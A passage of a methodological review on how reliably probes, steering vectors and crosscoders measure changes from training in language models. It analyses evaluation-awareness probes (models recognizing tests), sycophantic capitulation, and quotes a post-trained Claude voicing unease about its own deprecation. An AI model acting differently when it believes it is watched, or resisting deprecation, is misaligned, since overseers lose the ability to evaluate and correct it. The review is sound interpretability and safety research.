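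A probe trained on activations under the original prompt scored between 0.77 and 0.83 on those activations (where 1 is perfect), but between 0.16 and 0.73 on activations under the adapted prompts. New probes trained under each adapted prompt scored between 0.74 and 0.80. One possible explanation is that learning the task reorganized the model's representation of toxicity.

As a control, the researchers then padded a prompt to a matching length without optimizing it. Padding alone also degraded the old probe's performance, and it made the model worse at the task. An old probe's failure is therefore weak evidence that an adaptation has meaningfully changed a concept. The equivalent control for fine-tuning would be to train a second copy of the model for as long on unrelated data, then check whether the old probe also fails on that copy.

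Much of the movement in these experiments was the same for every comment. At layer 6, the average shift over all comments accounted for 95% of the squared movement under padding and for 96% to 98% under the three adaptations. At layer 18, the figures were 48% and 57% to 68%. The probe was scored on whether it assigned the right set of labels, which requires a threshold, so a constant shift could have caused some of its failures. Refitting only the old probe's offset b, with its direction fixed, would show how many.

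The constant part also accounted for little of the improvement in labelling. When Aleksandrov and colleagues added the average shift to the original model's activations at the end of the prompt, they recovered about 2% of that improvement, no more than with a random vector of the same length. Adding the average shift from the third method at every token of the answer recovered about 9%. By contrast, when they added the difference between two adaptations' activations on each comment to one of the adaptations at a late layer, they closed 83% to 92% of the gap between their next-token predictions.

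This is a warning about average projections in particular. The change in the average projection on v̂ is the dot product of the average shift and v̂, so it measures only the movement that all the examples share. In these experiments, this shared movement was large and mostly irrelevant to the improvement.

Even an ordinary conversation can change what a direction captures. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen and colleagues (2026) found that a model may represent a statement as factual at the start of a conversation and as non-factual by the end, or the reverse. Comparisons of a model before and after training should therefore use the same preceding text. If each version writes its own side of a long conversation, the results will reflect different contexts as well as different weights.

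### The emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

All these difficulties apply to the finding that post-training made Claude Sonnet 4.5 gloomier and less exuberant. Sofroniew and colleagues computed their emotion vectors on the post-trained model and also used them to measure the base model. Unlike in most of the other comparisons here, the fixed direction came from the later version of the model, so any mismatch between the vectors and the activations would affect the readings for the base model.

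The readings come from the colon after the word "Assistant". Across the emotions, the base and post-trained readings correlated at 0.83 on neutral prompts and 0.67 on emotionally challenging ones. The changes between the two models were very similar for both kinds of prompt (a correlation of 0.90) and were larger in later layers.

A simple rotation does not explain the pattern well. If post-training had rotated all the emotion vectors by a similar angle from their positions in the base model, the base model's readings would mostly be too close to zero, and the emotions with the strongest readings after training would appear to have changed the most. But when a user wrote of having cut off friends and family in favour of the chatbot, the "loving" and "empathetic" vectors were highly active in both models, and the notable changes were increases for "weary" and "gloomy" and decreases for "elated"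 and "jealous". Rotations that move different emotions' vectors in different ways remain possible.

The correlation of 0.90 is weaker support than it appears. Suppose post-training added the same vector Δ to every activation at that colon. The projection on each emotion vector v̂ᵢ would then change by Δ · v̂ᵢ for every prompt, so the changes on neutral and challenging prompts would correlate perfectly. The observed correlation is close to that. A constant shift is quite likely at this position, because a base model processes the colon as ordinary punctuation in a script, while post-training makes it the place where the model's own answer always begins.

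The finding may still be right. A model that had become gloomier in every situation would also show a constant shift, and Sofroniew and colleagues describe the change as a consistent, context-independent transformation. But we cannot tell from the correlation whether the model's mood changed or whether some other general change at the start of a response happens to have a component along "gloomy". A more direct test would be to add Δ to the base model's activations and read the results. Another would be to measure the change along vectors for unrelated concepts built from stories in the same way, as Tsatsos did with prompt length.

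The researchers also give two reasons to think that the vectors kept their meaning. First, other work on Sonnet 4.5, described in the model's system card, found that its representations were stable across post-training. Second, they cite the responses themselves. When told that it was basically perfect, the base model said it was flattered, while the post-trained model said such praise made it "a bit uncomfortable". When asked about being deprecated, the base model said it would accept the decision, while the post-trained model found "something unsettling about obsolescence".

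These examples fit the description well, but they come from prompts where the vectors had changed a lot, so they are not a representative sample. They also fit other descriptions, such as that the model had become franker or more willing to talk about itself.

Re-estimating the vectors on the base model would be unusually easy here, because the stories are fixed texts that a base model can process without following instructions. The contrast set would therefore be the same for both models. Hollowell's re-estimated vectors for Gemma 2 kept their arrangement relative to one another, but that arrangement would stay the same if all the vectors rotated together. To find out whether one model's "gloomy" vector works in the other, researchers need to compare the two vectors directly, and then check whether the base model also appears less gloomy when they measure it with its own vector.

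## Repeating the analysis with other definitions of the concept

Measuring Claude with a second set of emotion vectors would show whether a conclusion holds under one alternative choice. A sensitivity analysis repeats this test for every choice that researchers could reasonably have made differently. If fine-tuning lowers the projection on every defensible "evil" vector, the conclusion does not depend on the choice of vector. If it lowers some projections and raises others, at least one of the vectors needs a more specific name.

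### Listing the choices and crossing them

Social scientists face this problem whenever there are several reasonable ways to analyse the same data. One response is a multiverse analysis, which Linde, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Making Uncertainty Visible*, break into four steps:

1. List the decisions that could have gone differently.
2. Find legitimate alternatives for each.
3. Combine the alternatives, leaving out combinations that make no sense.
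4. Run the analysis on every remaining combination.

Each combination of decisions is a specification. Specification-curve analysis, a closely related method, charts the results with the decisions that produced them and tests all the specifications jointly.

A study of fine-tuning with three contrast sets, two token positions, four layers and two estimators would have 48 specifications, each yielding its own vector. As well as comparing the vectors, the researchers would need to use each one to recompute the conclusion, such as how far training moved the average projection. They would report all 48 results, because an average alone would hide any disagreement between them.

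Some conclusions hold up under this test. Linde and colleagues re-examined a finding that news outlets cover China more in countries that trade more with it. They varied six decisions, including which keywords identify an article about China, and ran 144 specifications. Every central estimate was positive, as in the original study, although some uncertainty intervals included zero. But a 2014 finding that hurricanes with feminine names cause more damage did not hold up when other researchers varied the analysis.

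Research on sentiment in news articles is a closer parallel to concept directions, because word lists for measuring sentiment differ in how they define "positive", as vectors do for "evil". Linde and colleagues cite a study that identified 37 such lists and found that switching lists can reverse a result.

Researchers still have to choose which alternatives to include, and any conclusion will look robust if the alternatives are nearly identical, or fragile if they are ones nobody would seriously use. Linde and colleagues recommend registering the important combinations in advance. Researchers can also use tests such as Klein's edited texts to exclude poor directions, if they apply the tests before seeing how each direction affects the conclusion. Even then, the share of specifications that agree is not the probability that the conclusion is true. If training lowers "evil" in 40 of 48 specifications,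 the conclusion is not necessarily 83% likely, because researchers chose the 48 deliberately and many of them share data.

### Thirty-six directions for one concept

Among concept directions, evaluation awareness has received the most thorough analysis of this kind. Safety evaluations would be misleading if a model behaved differently when it recognized a test, so several groups have looked for that recognition in activations. They usually compute the difference in mean activations between prompts that announce an evaluation and prompts that describe ordinary use, then score how well the resulting direction separates other prompts and compare scores across models. Chaudhary and colleagues reported in 2025 that the score rises with model size, but Manek reported the opposite trend in 2026.

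Many prompts could announce an evaluation, and the method has no rule for choosing among them. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, tested how much the choice matters by writing six framings that announce an evaluation and six that describe deployment. The study paired each evaluation framing with each deployment framing, giving 36 pairs. The task text was byte-for-byte identical throughout, so only the framings could make the probe directions differ.

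The main analysis used four Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and 400 test prompts labelled as testing or deployment. For each direction, Noël computed the AUROC at every layer and took the largest distance from 0.5 as the score. The score ranges from 0 (no separation) to 0.5 (perfect separation). The table shows three pairs with the same evaluation framing, which tells the model that an oversight team is monitoring it. The last column gives the correlation between the score and the logarithm of model size.

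| Deployment framing | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent partway through a job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| A model behind a production service | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| A private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

A researcher who used the first pair would report that larger models are more aware of being tested, and one who used the third would report that they are less aware. Across all 36 pairs, the correlation ranged from −0.988 to +0.939, with 21 positive and 15 negative. A correlation based on four models can make a pattern look stronger than it is. In the bottom row, for example, the whole decline occurs between the two smallest models.

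The results also show why every combination of framings needs to be tested. When the evaluation framing was about oversight, changing the deployment framing from the agent to the private chat changed the correlation from +0.94 to −0.82. When the evaluation framing was about a benchmark, the same change took the correlation from −0.67 to 0.00. Someone who tested the deployment framings with only one of these evaluation framings would have drawn the wrong conclusion about their effect with the other.

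All six evaluation framings produced both positive and negative correlations, depending on the deployment framing. That alone proves little, because coin tosses would produce the same result 83% of the time. Noël therefore split the test prompts into random halves and measured the trend with size separately on each half. The 36 trends correlated at 0.776 between halves, which gives an estimated reliability of 0.874 for the full set of prompts, so they are not just noise from the choice of test prompts. Both halves used the same models, so this test does not show that a given framing would produce the same trend in other models.

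Noël's account of this analysis shows how flexible a sensitivity analysis can be. The original plan was to call the signs stable if at least 75% of them agreed between halves, but only 70% did. A revised test used only the quarter of framings with the steepest trends and a threshold of 90%, and the signs passed. Both numbers in the revised test had been chosen after seeing the data, so Noël discarded it, disclosed the episode and relied on the 0.874 instead.

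The directions also differed between pairs of framings. Across ten models, two directions built from the same pair on different task texts had an average cosine of 0.9995. Directions built from different pairs had an average cosine of 0.3749, or an angle of about 68 degrees. For two directions that far apart, the angle condition for the toy model's three teams implies that a shift would have to lie within about 22 degrees of one to guarantee the same sign on both.

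The 0.9995 is less reassuring than it looks because the same two blocks of text surround every task, so the subtraction mostly cancels the tasks and leaves the difference between the blocks. A single task text gave nearly the same direction as the full set (cosine 0.9925). Checking only whether the direction is stable across examples would miss that another wording of the same idea gives a very different direction.

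### Why more framings help and more test items barely do

The psychologist Lee Cronbach and his colleagues developed generalizability theory for measurements that depend on choices like these. Suppose students answer several essay questions. A hard question lowers everyone's marks without changing the ranking, but a question about football can change the ranking because it favours students who follow football. Averaging over more questions reduces this second effect, while having more people mark the same question does not.

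Here the models take the place of the students, and the framings and test items are two kinds of question. The theory divides the variance of the scores into parts and combines some of them into a coefficient:

Eρ² = V(model) / [V(model) + V(model × framing)/k + V(model × item)/n + V(rest)/(kn)]

Here k is the number of framings, and n is the number of blocks of test items. V(model) is the variance between models after averaging over everything else. V(model × framing) measures how much the differences between models change with the framing, V(model × item) measures how much they change with the test items, and V(rest) is the remaining variance. If a framing raises every model's score equally, that increase does not enter the formula, because it leaves the ranking unchanged. The coefficient ranges from 0 to 1, and researchers conventionally require at least 0.80.

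Noël obtained a coefficient of 0.018 for one framing and the full set of test items. The published coefficients imply the following approximate variances, with the variance between models set to 1.

| Part of the variance | Relative size |
|---|---|
| Model | 1 |
| Model × framing | 45.5 |
| Model × item | 3.4 |
| Rest | 33 |

Putting these numbers into the formula shows what larger studies would gain. The original design had four blocks of items.

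| Framings | Blocks of items | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.018 |
| 1 | 40 | 0.021 |
| 10 | 4 | 0.14 |
| 100 | 4 | 0.42 |
| Unlimited | 4 | 0.54 |

With one framing, the term of 45.5 stays in the denominator however many items the researchers add. Ten framings reduce it to 4.55. (These figures treat the framings as independent draws. Combining six framings with six others yields less information than 36 independent pairs would, and Noël's coefficient for the full crossed design is 0.257.)

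Differences between the models account for only 0.8% of the total variance in the scores. The models' ranking also varied with the framing, with the smallest model first under 11 of the 36 pairs and the largest first under 14. But the 0.8% comes from just four models, which may be about equally aware of being tested, since their scores averaged over the framings differ by at most 0.023. In two other series of models, the share was 2.3–3.2% for Qwen3 and 13.1% for OLMo-2. In every series, changing the framing altered the differences between models more than changing the test items did.

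The number of framings a study needs depends on how much the models differ. With the variance measured in Qwen2.5 and the existing test items, no number of framings would reach 0.80. Noël estimates that about nine would be enough if the models differed as much as the published scores suggest. This assumption is generous because those scores came from single framings, so their spread includes the effect that extra framings are supposed to average out. With the variance measured in OLMo-2, a study would need ten. It would need 56 evaluation framings if the analysis treated the two halves of each pair as separate choices.

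Noël also wrote 12 versions of the scoring procedure, all consistent with the same published description. They differed in details that the description left open, such as which layers to include and whether to count tokens that contain only spaces. The choice of version accounted for 27.5% of the variance, more than any other single component. During the project, a change in how a file encoded line breaks reversed the sign of a headline result.

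### Directions with no content

A score also needs a baseline. The test prompts labelled "testing" are synthetic multiple-choice questions, while those labelled "deployment" are real user requests. A classifier that only counted words separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.993, helped by words such as "choice". Almost any direction that responds to prompt format will therefore separate them to some extent. The score also takes the best layer and ignores the sign of the separation, so a meaningless direction has dozens of chances to score well.

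Noël measured how well such directions do by adapting Hewitt and Liang's control tasks to directions that need no training. Manek's direction came from 204 questions, each paired with a copy that had the answer letter swapped. For the control, Noël randomly swapped which member of each pair counted as the positive example, then computed the difference in means as before. This keeps the texts and the method but makes the labels meaningless.

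Manek's released code contained two prompt formats and no record of which one had produced the published scores, so Noël tried both on four models. The meaningless directions' average scores were between 70% and 116% of the published scores. For the largest model, the published score was 0.190, and the meaningless directions averaged 0.220 in one format and 0.203 in the other. One model's published score exceeded its baseline by at least two standard deviations in the first format, and two other models' scores did so in the second.

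A high baseline does not necessarily invalidate a comparison, since it cannot create a trend if it is equally high for every model. When Noël subtracted the part of Chaudhary and colleagues' scores that comes from picking the best layer, the correlation with model size fell only from +0.600 to +0.561, although this was the only correction the released data allowed. A study of training could check whether the baseline has moved by measuring meaningless directions before and after fine-tuning.

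Manek's other finding, about how deep in the network the best layer lies and how that depth changes with model size, was less robust. When Noël resampled the test items, the best layer typically moved across 26% of the network, and across 83% in the worst case, because many layers scored almost equally well. The depth may still change with size, but this method is too imprecise to show it.

Chaudhary and colleagues left the Qwen models out of their main analysis because the small ones scored unusually high, and cited reports that Qwen's training data contained benchmark questions. Under Noël's framings, the small Qwen models outscored the large ones in 18 of 36 cases. Contamination should raise a model's score under any framing, so the small models' high scores alone are weak evidence of it.

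### Were the framings too diverse?

One objection is that the correlations vary so widely because Noël chose unusually varied framings. Noël replies that both published correlations fall inside the range that the 36 pairs produced. This reply is weak because that range, from −0.988 to +0.939, includes nearly every possible correlation, so the published ones would have fallen inside it even if the framings had been bizarre.

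The wording of the framings is a better defence. Noël prints the prompts for the three pairs in the table above, and they read like prompts a researcher might write. All three deployment framings describe common uses of a language model. Still, Noël accepts that a designed set is not a sample of what researchers write, so the size of the framing effect is specific to this design. Crossing prompts collected from published studies would give a better estimate.

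Noël compared models of different sizes and did not train any of them, so the results do not show how much framings matter when researchers compare a model before and after training. The effect could be smaller, because two versions of one model probably respond to a given wording more similarly than two separate models do. But fine-tuning may change the concept only slightly, and then even a small difference in how the two versions respond to a framing could reverse the sign of the measured change.

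The same design would work for studying training. Researchers could write six descriptions of evil and six of its absence, build a vector from each of the 36 pairs, and use each vector to measure the same fine-tuned models. In the formula, the training methods would take the place of the models. A high coefficient would show that the vectors largely agree on how the methods compare, but not that they measure evil, since all 36 could share a bias towards melodrama.

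### Conclusions that held, and one that held only in part

Some findings hold when the analysis changes. Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*, studied sentiment directions in English, Hausa and Yoruba. They repeatedly split their topics into halves, computed a direction from each half as a difference in means, and measured the cosine between the two directions. The directions were most consistent in English and least consistent in Yoruba. When they used activations from the last token, this order held in all 77 comparisons they could complete, across four models and 20 ways of dividing the topics between choosing a layer and testing it. When they averaged activations over the text, it held in 56 of 65.

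The ranking of the cosines is robust, but the individual values were much less stable, so any one of them could mislead. For Yoruba in one model, the cosine ranged from −0.117 to 0.275 depending on how the topics were divided. The 20 divisions also reused the same 25 topics, so they are not 20 independent replications.

The study also suggests that a consistent direction may reflect something other than the intended concept. In one case, the layer with the most consistent Yoruba direction had a cosine of 0.943 between halves of the data, but that direction was almost identical to one that separated long sentences from short ones (cosine 0.997). Said and colleagues excluded layers where the two directions overlapped too much, and their overlap threshold affected which results they could report.

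A study of pretraining gives a more mixed picture. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, asked whether training starts to act on a concept before a probe can easily read it. They examined 12 concepts, such as part of speech, at 19 points in the training of two small Pythia models. A probe for part of speech has 15 independent directions, which together form a subspace. The researchers measured how much of the loss gradient's squared length fell inside that subspace, compared with a random subspace of the same size:

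engagement = log₂(share inside the concept's subspace / share expected for a random one)

In the smaller model, activations have 1,024 dimensions, so a random 15-dimensional subspace would hold about 1.5% of their squared length on average. If the concept's subspace held 6%, the engagement would be 2, because 6% is 1.5% doubled twice. The researchers then subtracted the engagement of a control probe trained on random labels and called the result Concept Energy.

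For part of speech in the smaller model, using fewer of the probe's directions barely changed the shape of the Concept Energy curve over training. The median rank correlation with the curve from all the directions was at least 0.93 with 4, 8 or 12 directions, and 0.85 with one. Probes trained on separate halves of the data also produced similar curves, with a median correlation of 0.93.

These tests varied how much of a probe the researchers used and which sentences they trained it on, but all of them defined part of speech by the same grammatical labels. Wang and colleagues' main conclusion was that the first clear peak in Concept Energy usually came before the time when the probe improved fastest. This conclusion was also less robust than the curves. The table shows the results of summarizing the same curves in other ways.

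| Time assigned to the Concept Energy curve | Smaller model: earlier / same / later | Larger model: earlier / same / later |
|---|---|---|
| First clear peak | 11 / 1 / 0 | 9 / 2 / 1 |
| Highest point | 8 / 2 / 2 | 7 / 3 / 2 |
| Point where half the total area has accumulated | 4 / 5 / 3 | 4 / 5 / 3 |

Each cell counts the concepts, out of 12, whose Concept Energy event came before, at about the same time as, or after the probe's fastest improvement. Wang and colleagues prefer the first peak because their hypothesis concerns when training first engages with a concept, which is reasonable. But readers told only about the correlations of 0.93 might assume that the order of events was equally robust.

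### Circuits depend on analytic choices too

Researchers who want to avoid concept directions sometimes look instead for a circuit, a small part of the network that is supposed to carry out a particular task. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) examined how much circuits depend on the analysis, using GPT-2 small and the task of completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name.

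Mahale varied seven analysis choices, including how to rank connections, how to disable them and how to score the result, using only options from published software. Of 15,840 specifications, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed rule turned each circuit into a short statement of which layers the task mainly depends on (early, middle or late) and how many components it depends on. The statements differed in 73.2% of pairs. In the most common statement (41%), the task depended on many components, mainly in early layers. In the next most common (28%), it depended on a few components, mainly in late layers.

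Much of this disagreement arose because the circuits ranged in size from 10 to 10,000 connections. When Mahale left size out of the statements and compared only circuits with the same number of connections, the statements differed in 27.1% of pairs, compared with 38.2% for random circuits. The methods therefore found something about the model, but two competent analysts could still easily disagree about where the behaviour is located. The result covers one small model and one task, and the specifications that produced a circuit were unbalanced, with 52% using the same scoring metric.

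The study also shows why researchers should recompute the conclusion for every specification, as well as comparing the circuits or vectors. The choice of metric explained only 0.7% of the variation in circuit size, yet standardizing it reduced disagreement between statements from 73.2% to 59.4%, more than standardizing any other choice. The method of disabling connections and the altered text used to do so together explained 78.8% of the variation in size, but standardizing the method reduced disagreement only to 70.1%.

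### What the training studies varied

Most of the training studies tested some alternatives, and a single change sometimes had a large effect. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* built its directions from the activation at the prompt's last token. In five of six models, the direction separated tests from deployment best in the middle or later layers. In the sixth, Nemotron3-49B, it worked only in the first few layers and was close to chance after that, so the paper also reports results averaged over all the prompt's tokens for that model.

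The studies paid much less attention to the definition of the concept. Grant and colleagues tested six traits and a second judge, but each trait had only one description, which both judges used. Tang and colleagues built their vectors with Anthropic's method, unchanged. Yang and colleagues came closest to trying another definition, by using three separate directions for toxicity and a vector made from ten words.

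Trying other definitions often takes little compute, because measuring trained models along another vector requires only running them on text. Noël's main results, from ten models, took about six hours on one consumer graphics card. Testing preventative steering in full takes more compute, because each new definition requires another training run. Researchers could test just the few alternatives that matter most there, as Linde and colleagues suggest for computationally demanding work.

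The table lists the main choices that seven of the studies varied and those that they held fixed.

| Study | Varied | Held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Model | Labelled comments behind the probe, layer of the probe, estimator, source of the training pairs |
| Yang and colleagues | Model, number of neurons counted as toxic, source of the vector used for editing | Labelled comments behind the probe, layer of the probe, training pairs, toxicity classifier |
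| Grant and colleagues | Trait, model, training data, steering strength, judge | Description of each trait, estimator, relative depth of the steering layer |
| Tang and colleagues | Trait, model, steering strength, safety test | Description of each trait, estimator, steering layer for each model |
| *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* | Model, layer, test data, token position for one model | The 16 pairs of prompts behind the direction, estimator |
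| Ruellan and Benavides-Prado | Model, training method, order of the tasks | Prompts behind the direction, layer, token position, estimator |
| Wang and colleagues | Concept, model, layer, number of probe directions, amount of probe data, timing rule | Labels for each concept, linear form of the probe |

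## Evidence that does not depend on the chosen direction

Even 36 "evil" vectors could share a bias. Other kinds of evidence would be the same whichever vector the researchers had chosen. Each kind removes the argument's dependence on one of the researchers' choices, but not on others.

### Scoring behaviour independently

A score for a model's responses doesn't use its activations, but it can still have the same errors as the direction. The score is independent only if the judge did not label or filter the contrast set and its instructions don't come from the description used to build that set. The test questions should also be new. Using a different judge model is not enough if its instructions still come from the same description, as they did for Grant and colleagues' second judge.

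Evidence is easiest to keep independent of the chosen direction when the questions have known answers. To study sycophancy, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, asked eight models trivia questions and then pushed back with lines such as "Are you certain about that?" They counted a flip when a model abandoned a correct answer for a wrong one. A Claude model judged which answer each response committed to, and the researchers used its verdicts both to define the contrast set and to score the results. The two therefore overlap, but the dataset lists the accepted answers, so the judge didn't have to decide what counts as sycophancy. One of the researchers also graded 200 responses and agreed with the judge on 81% of them. The judge marked 14 answers wrong that the researcher considered right and did the reverse 6 times, so it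 probably overstated how often the models flipped.

Comparing two responses can be easier than rating one when there is no answer key. *Don't Ask* (2026) tested probes by steering models in opposite directions and asking an outside judge which response was closer to the named end of the scale. The judge picked the response steered toward that end 63% to 97% of the time, depending on the model and concept, compared with 50% for guessing.

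Researchers still have to decide which behaviour stands for the concept. A test that counts flipped answers to trivia questions, for example, doesn't measure flattery. Behaviour alone also can't show what changed inside the model, which is what explanations of training are about.

### Removing what lies behind a probe score

Intervening on a model's internals can show how they affect its behaviour. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) used interventions to test whether the parts of a model that produce a probe's score also produce the model's text. They replaced the blocks of neurons in Gemma 2 2B with an approximation made of many features, only a few of which are active at once. For each prompt, they traced which features contributed to the probe's score and which to the model's choice of next token. They then removed features and measured the effect on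 both.

| Features removed | Toxicity score | Next tokens changed | Truthfulness score | Next tokens changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 102.5 | 0% | 41.9 | 0% |
| Those behind the probe score only | 41.3 | 0% | 29.8 | 25% |
| Those behind the next token only | 101.8 | 100% | 41.8 | 100% |
| Those behind both | 36.5 | 38% | 2.9 | 67% |

Removing the features behind the toxicity score alone cut the score by 60% without changing any next tokens. If training had the same effect, a study that relied on the probe would report a large drop in toxicity even though the model's next tokens had not changed.

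Palit and colleagues conclude that a model uses separate machinery to encode a concept and to produce its output, but part of that separation comes from how they chose the features. The second row contains only features that the tracing had not linked to the next token, so removing them was unlikely to change that token. The bottom row shows that other features serve both purposes. The test also measures the effect on only one token. A model that reads a toxic quotation in a harassment report might continue with "removed" whether or not it recognized the toxicity, but that recognition could still affect what it writes several sentences later.

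Aamir and Bin Adil tested whether removing a direction changes behaviour over a whole response. They computed the difference in means between flips and non-flips within each question, to cancel out the question's content, and scored the direction on held-out questions. They had set a minimum AUROC of 0.70 for a usable direction in advance. They then removed the direction at every layer in three models.

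| Model | AUROC | Flips before removal | Change in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778 | 17.8% | −4.8 (−8.3 to −1.2) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710 | 21.2% | +1.4 (−2.0 to +4.8) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.632 | 24.0% | −2.1 (−5.9 to +2.1) |

Only the best-validated direction had a clear effect. The direction in the smallest model separated flips from non-flips better than directions computed from shuffled labels, so anyone who tested only for statistical significance would have reported it as a discovery.

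Aamir and Bin Adil infer that a probe's quality predicts whether its direction matters causally, but three models are thin evidence for that. The changes in the two Qwen models differ by 2.7 points, which is about one standard error. The difference between Qwen2.5-7B and Llama is clearer, at about two and a half standard errors, but the software used to remove the direction made Llama fall into repetitive loops in 13% of its responses. The researchers' plan also required a test on Qwen2.5-14B, whose direction had an AUROC of 0.720, but they postponed it to save money.

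Even in Qwen2.5-7B, about three-quarters of the flips remained. As the researchers say, the result shows that the direction contributes to capitulation in one model.

### Different vectors with one effect, and one effect with two names

A successful intervention still doesn't establish what the direction represents. In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint pointing to a wrong answer, such as the supposed opinion of a Stanford professor. They counted a model's written reasoning as faithful if it mentioned the hint, and built steering vectors to make such mentions more common. Two of the vectors were differences in means, one computed from the model's own responses and one from templates. The other two were optimized to make chosen sentences more likely.

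On MMLU, where steering worked best, the four vectors raised the share of Gemma 3 12B's responses that mentioned the hint by 24 to 28 percentage points. Yet the optimized vectors were almost perpendicular to the differences in means, with cosines no larger than 0.04 in either direction. (The cosines come from vectors built for GPQA, a set of harder science questions, where the effects were much smaller. The comparison would be stronger if both numbers came from MMLU.)

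If nearly perpendicular vectors can have the same effect, "the faithfulness direction" doesn't refer to a single vector. Researchers who studied training by measuring the projection on one of these vectors would learn almost nothing about the projection on another.

The name is also doubtful. On MMLU, the share of hint-following responses that failed to mention the hint fell from 31% to 5%, as one would expect if steering improved faithfulness. On GPQA, that share hardly changed (39% to 37%), although overall mentions rose from 55% to 62%. Most of the extra mentions came from responses that had not followed the hint, so "mentioning the hint" would be a more accurate name. One unvalidated judge scored all the responses and also labelled the contrast set for one vector. The other three vectors did not use its labels and worked about as well, so shared labels do not explain the similar effects.

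Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, found the reverse problem, where two vectors with different names are nearly the same. One was for Kantian ethics, which judges an act by the rule it follows, and the other was for utilitarianism, which judges it by the welfare it produces. Xu and Sun built each vector by contrasting an instruction to apply the framework with a neutral instruction. A judge scored every response from 0 to 1 for how well it applied each framework.

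To check the scoring, the researchers also gave the model the instructions directly. An instruction to use one framework raised that framework's score and lowered the other's, for a combined change of 0.75 to 1. The Kantian and utilitarian vectors moved both scores in the same way, and their results differed by a few hundredths at most. At the stronger of the two settings, between a twentieth and a third of the paired responses were identical word for word, so no judge could score them differently.

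The geometry explains why. Write the two unit vectors as

v_K = s + d and v_U = s − d

where s is what they share and d is what distinguishes them. Since both have length 1, s and d are perpendicular, and the cosine between the vectors is

v_K · v_U = ‖s‖² − ‖d‖² = 1 − 2‖d‖²

The distinguishing part made up only 5% to 8% of the squared length, so the cosine was between 0.84 and 0.90. The shared part resembled the effect of an instruction to apply an unspecified ethical framework.

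Vectors for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone, built in the same way, passed this test, since each moved responses towards its own tone. But the ethical vectors had weak effects at the strengths used in the main experiment, and the two judges agreed poorly on the Kantian score. Stronger steering mostly moved responses towards the Kantian framework whichever vector the researchers used, so it did not show that the ethical vectors matched their names.

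The most direct way to test a vector's name is to compare the named target with a competing one, as the experiment on evil and dread did informally. The result can still depend on which competitor researchers choose, because a vector that passes against dread could fail against melodrama.

### Sparse autoencoders and crosscoders

Another approach is to let an algorithm find the directions. A sparse autoencoder approximates each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary:

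fⱼ = max(0, eⱼ · h + cⱼ)

ĥ = b + Σⱼ fⱼ dⱼ

The vectors eⱼ and numbers cⱼ determine how strongly each dictionary entry, called a latent, is active. The latent then contributes fⱼ times its vector dⱼ to the reconstruction ĥ. Training adjusts all of these to reduce

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σⱼ fⱼ

The loss used to train a dictionary of latents has two terms. The first penalizes inaccurate reconstructions, and the second penalizes active latents, which pushes most of them to zero on any given text. Researchers do not supply a contrast set. Dictionary sizes range from 256 latents in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) to more than 100,000.

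*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) applies an autoencoder trained on the original Gemma 3 1B to fine-tuned versions of the model. It argues that any change in the latents must reflect a change in the model, because the autoencoder stays the same. That is correct, but the autoencoder's dictionary is a large set of fixed directions, so a concept whose direction has rotated can look weakened here too.

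A crosscoder avoids this by learning one dictionary for both models:

1. Run the same texts through the model before and after training, and record both activations for each token.
2. Convert each pair of activations into a single list of latent strengths fⱼ, most of them zero.
3. Reconstruct each model's activation from those shared strengths, using a separate vector dⱼ for each model.
4. Compare the lengths of each latent's two vectors.

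Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. They used the measure

Δⱼ = ½ [1 + (‖dⱼ chat‖ − ‖dⱼ base‖) / max(‖dⱼ chat‖, ‖dⱼ base‖)]

A latent with the same length in both models gets a score of 0.5. One with length 2 in the chat model and 1 in the base model gets 0.75, and one with length 0 in the base model gets 1. Earlier researchers had interpreted latents with scores near 1 as concepts that chat training introduced.

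Many of the latents that look exclusive to the chat model are products of the crosscoder's loss. Suppose a latent should contribute c to a model's activation, and the crosscoder reconstructs r. The loss is (c − r)² + λr, which is lowest at r = c − λ/2, or at zero if that is negative. With λ = 1, a contribution of 2 in the chat model shrinks to 1.5, while a contribution of 0.4 in the base model shrinks to zero. The latent then looks exclusive to the chat model although both models have it. The crosscoder can also represent a shared concept with one latent for the chat model and a combination of others for the base model.

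Minder and colleagues found that most of the 3,176 apparently chat-only latents had one of these problems. Keeping only the most active latents in each batch, instead of penalizing all of them, largely solved both. To test the improved crosscoder causally, they added the chat model's contribution from chosen latents to the base model's activations and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. Over the first few tokens of a response, the half of the selected latents with the highest Δ closed 50% of the gap between this hybrid's predictions and the chat model's, compared with 6% for the half with the lowest Δ.

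The main advantage of this method is that its evidence about training requires no concept names. The evidence is incomplete, because over full responses the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct mattered at least as much as the part it captured. Minder and colleagues also cannot tell whether training created a latent or changed which texts an existing one responds to.

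Researchers still name the latents they find, by summarizing the texts that activate each one most. One latent responded to false statements by the user. Another, which they linked to stereotypes, responded to a user who disliked French people but not at all to a question about building a bomb. Sharkey and colleagues warn that this procedure often produces plausible explanations even for arbitrary directions. In one experiment they describe, people interpreted the same direction in a language model very differently depending on which dataset the examples came from.

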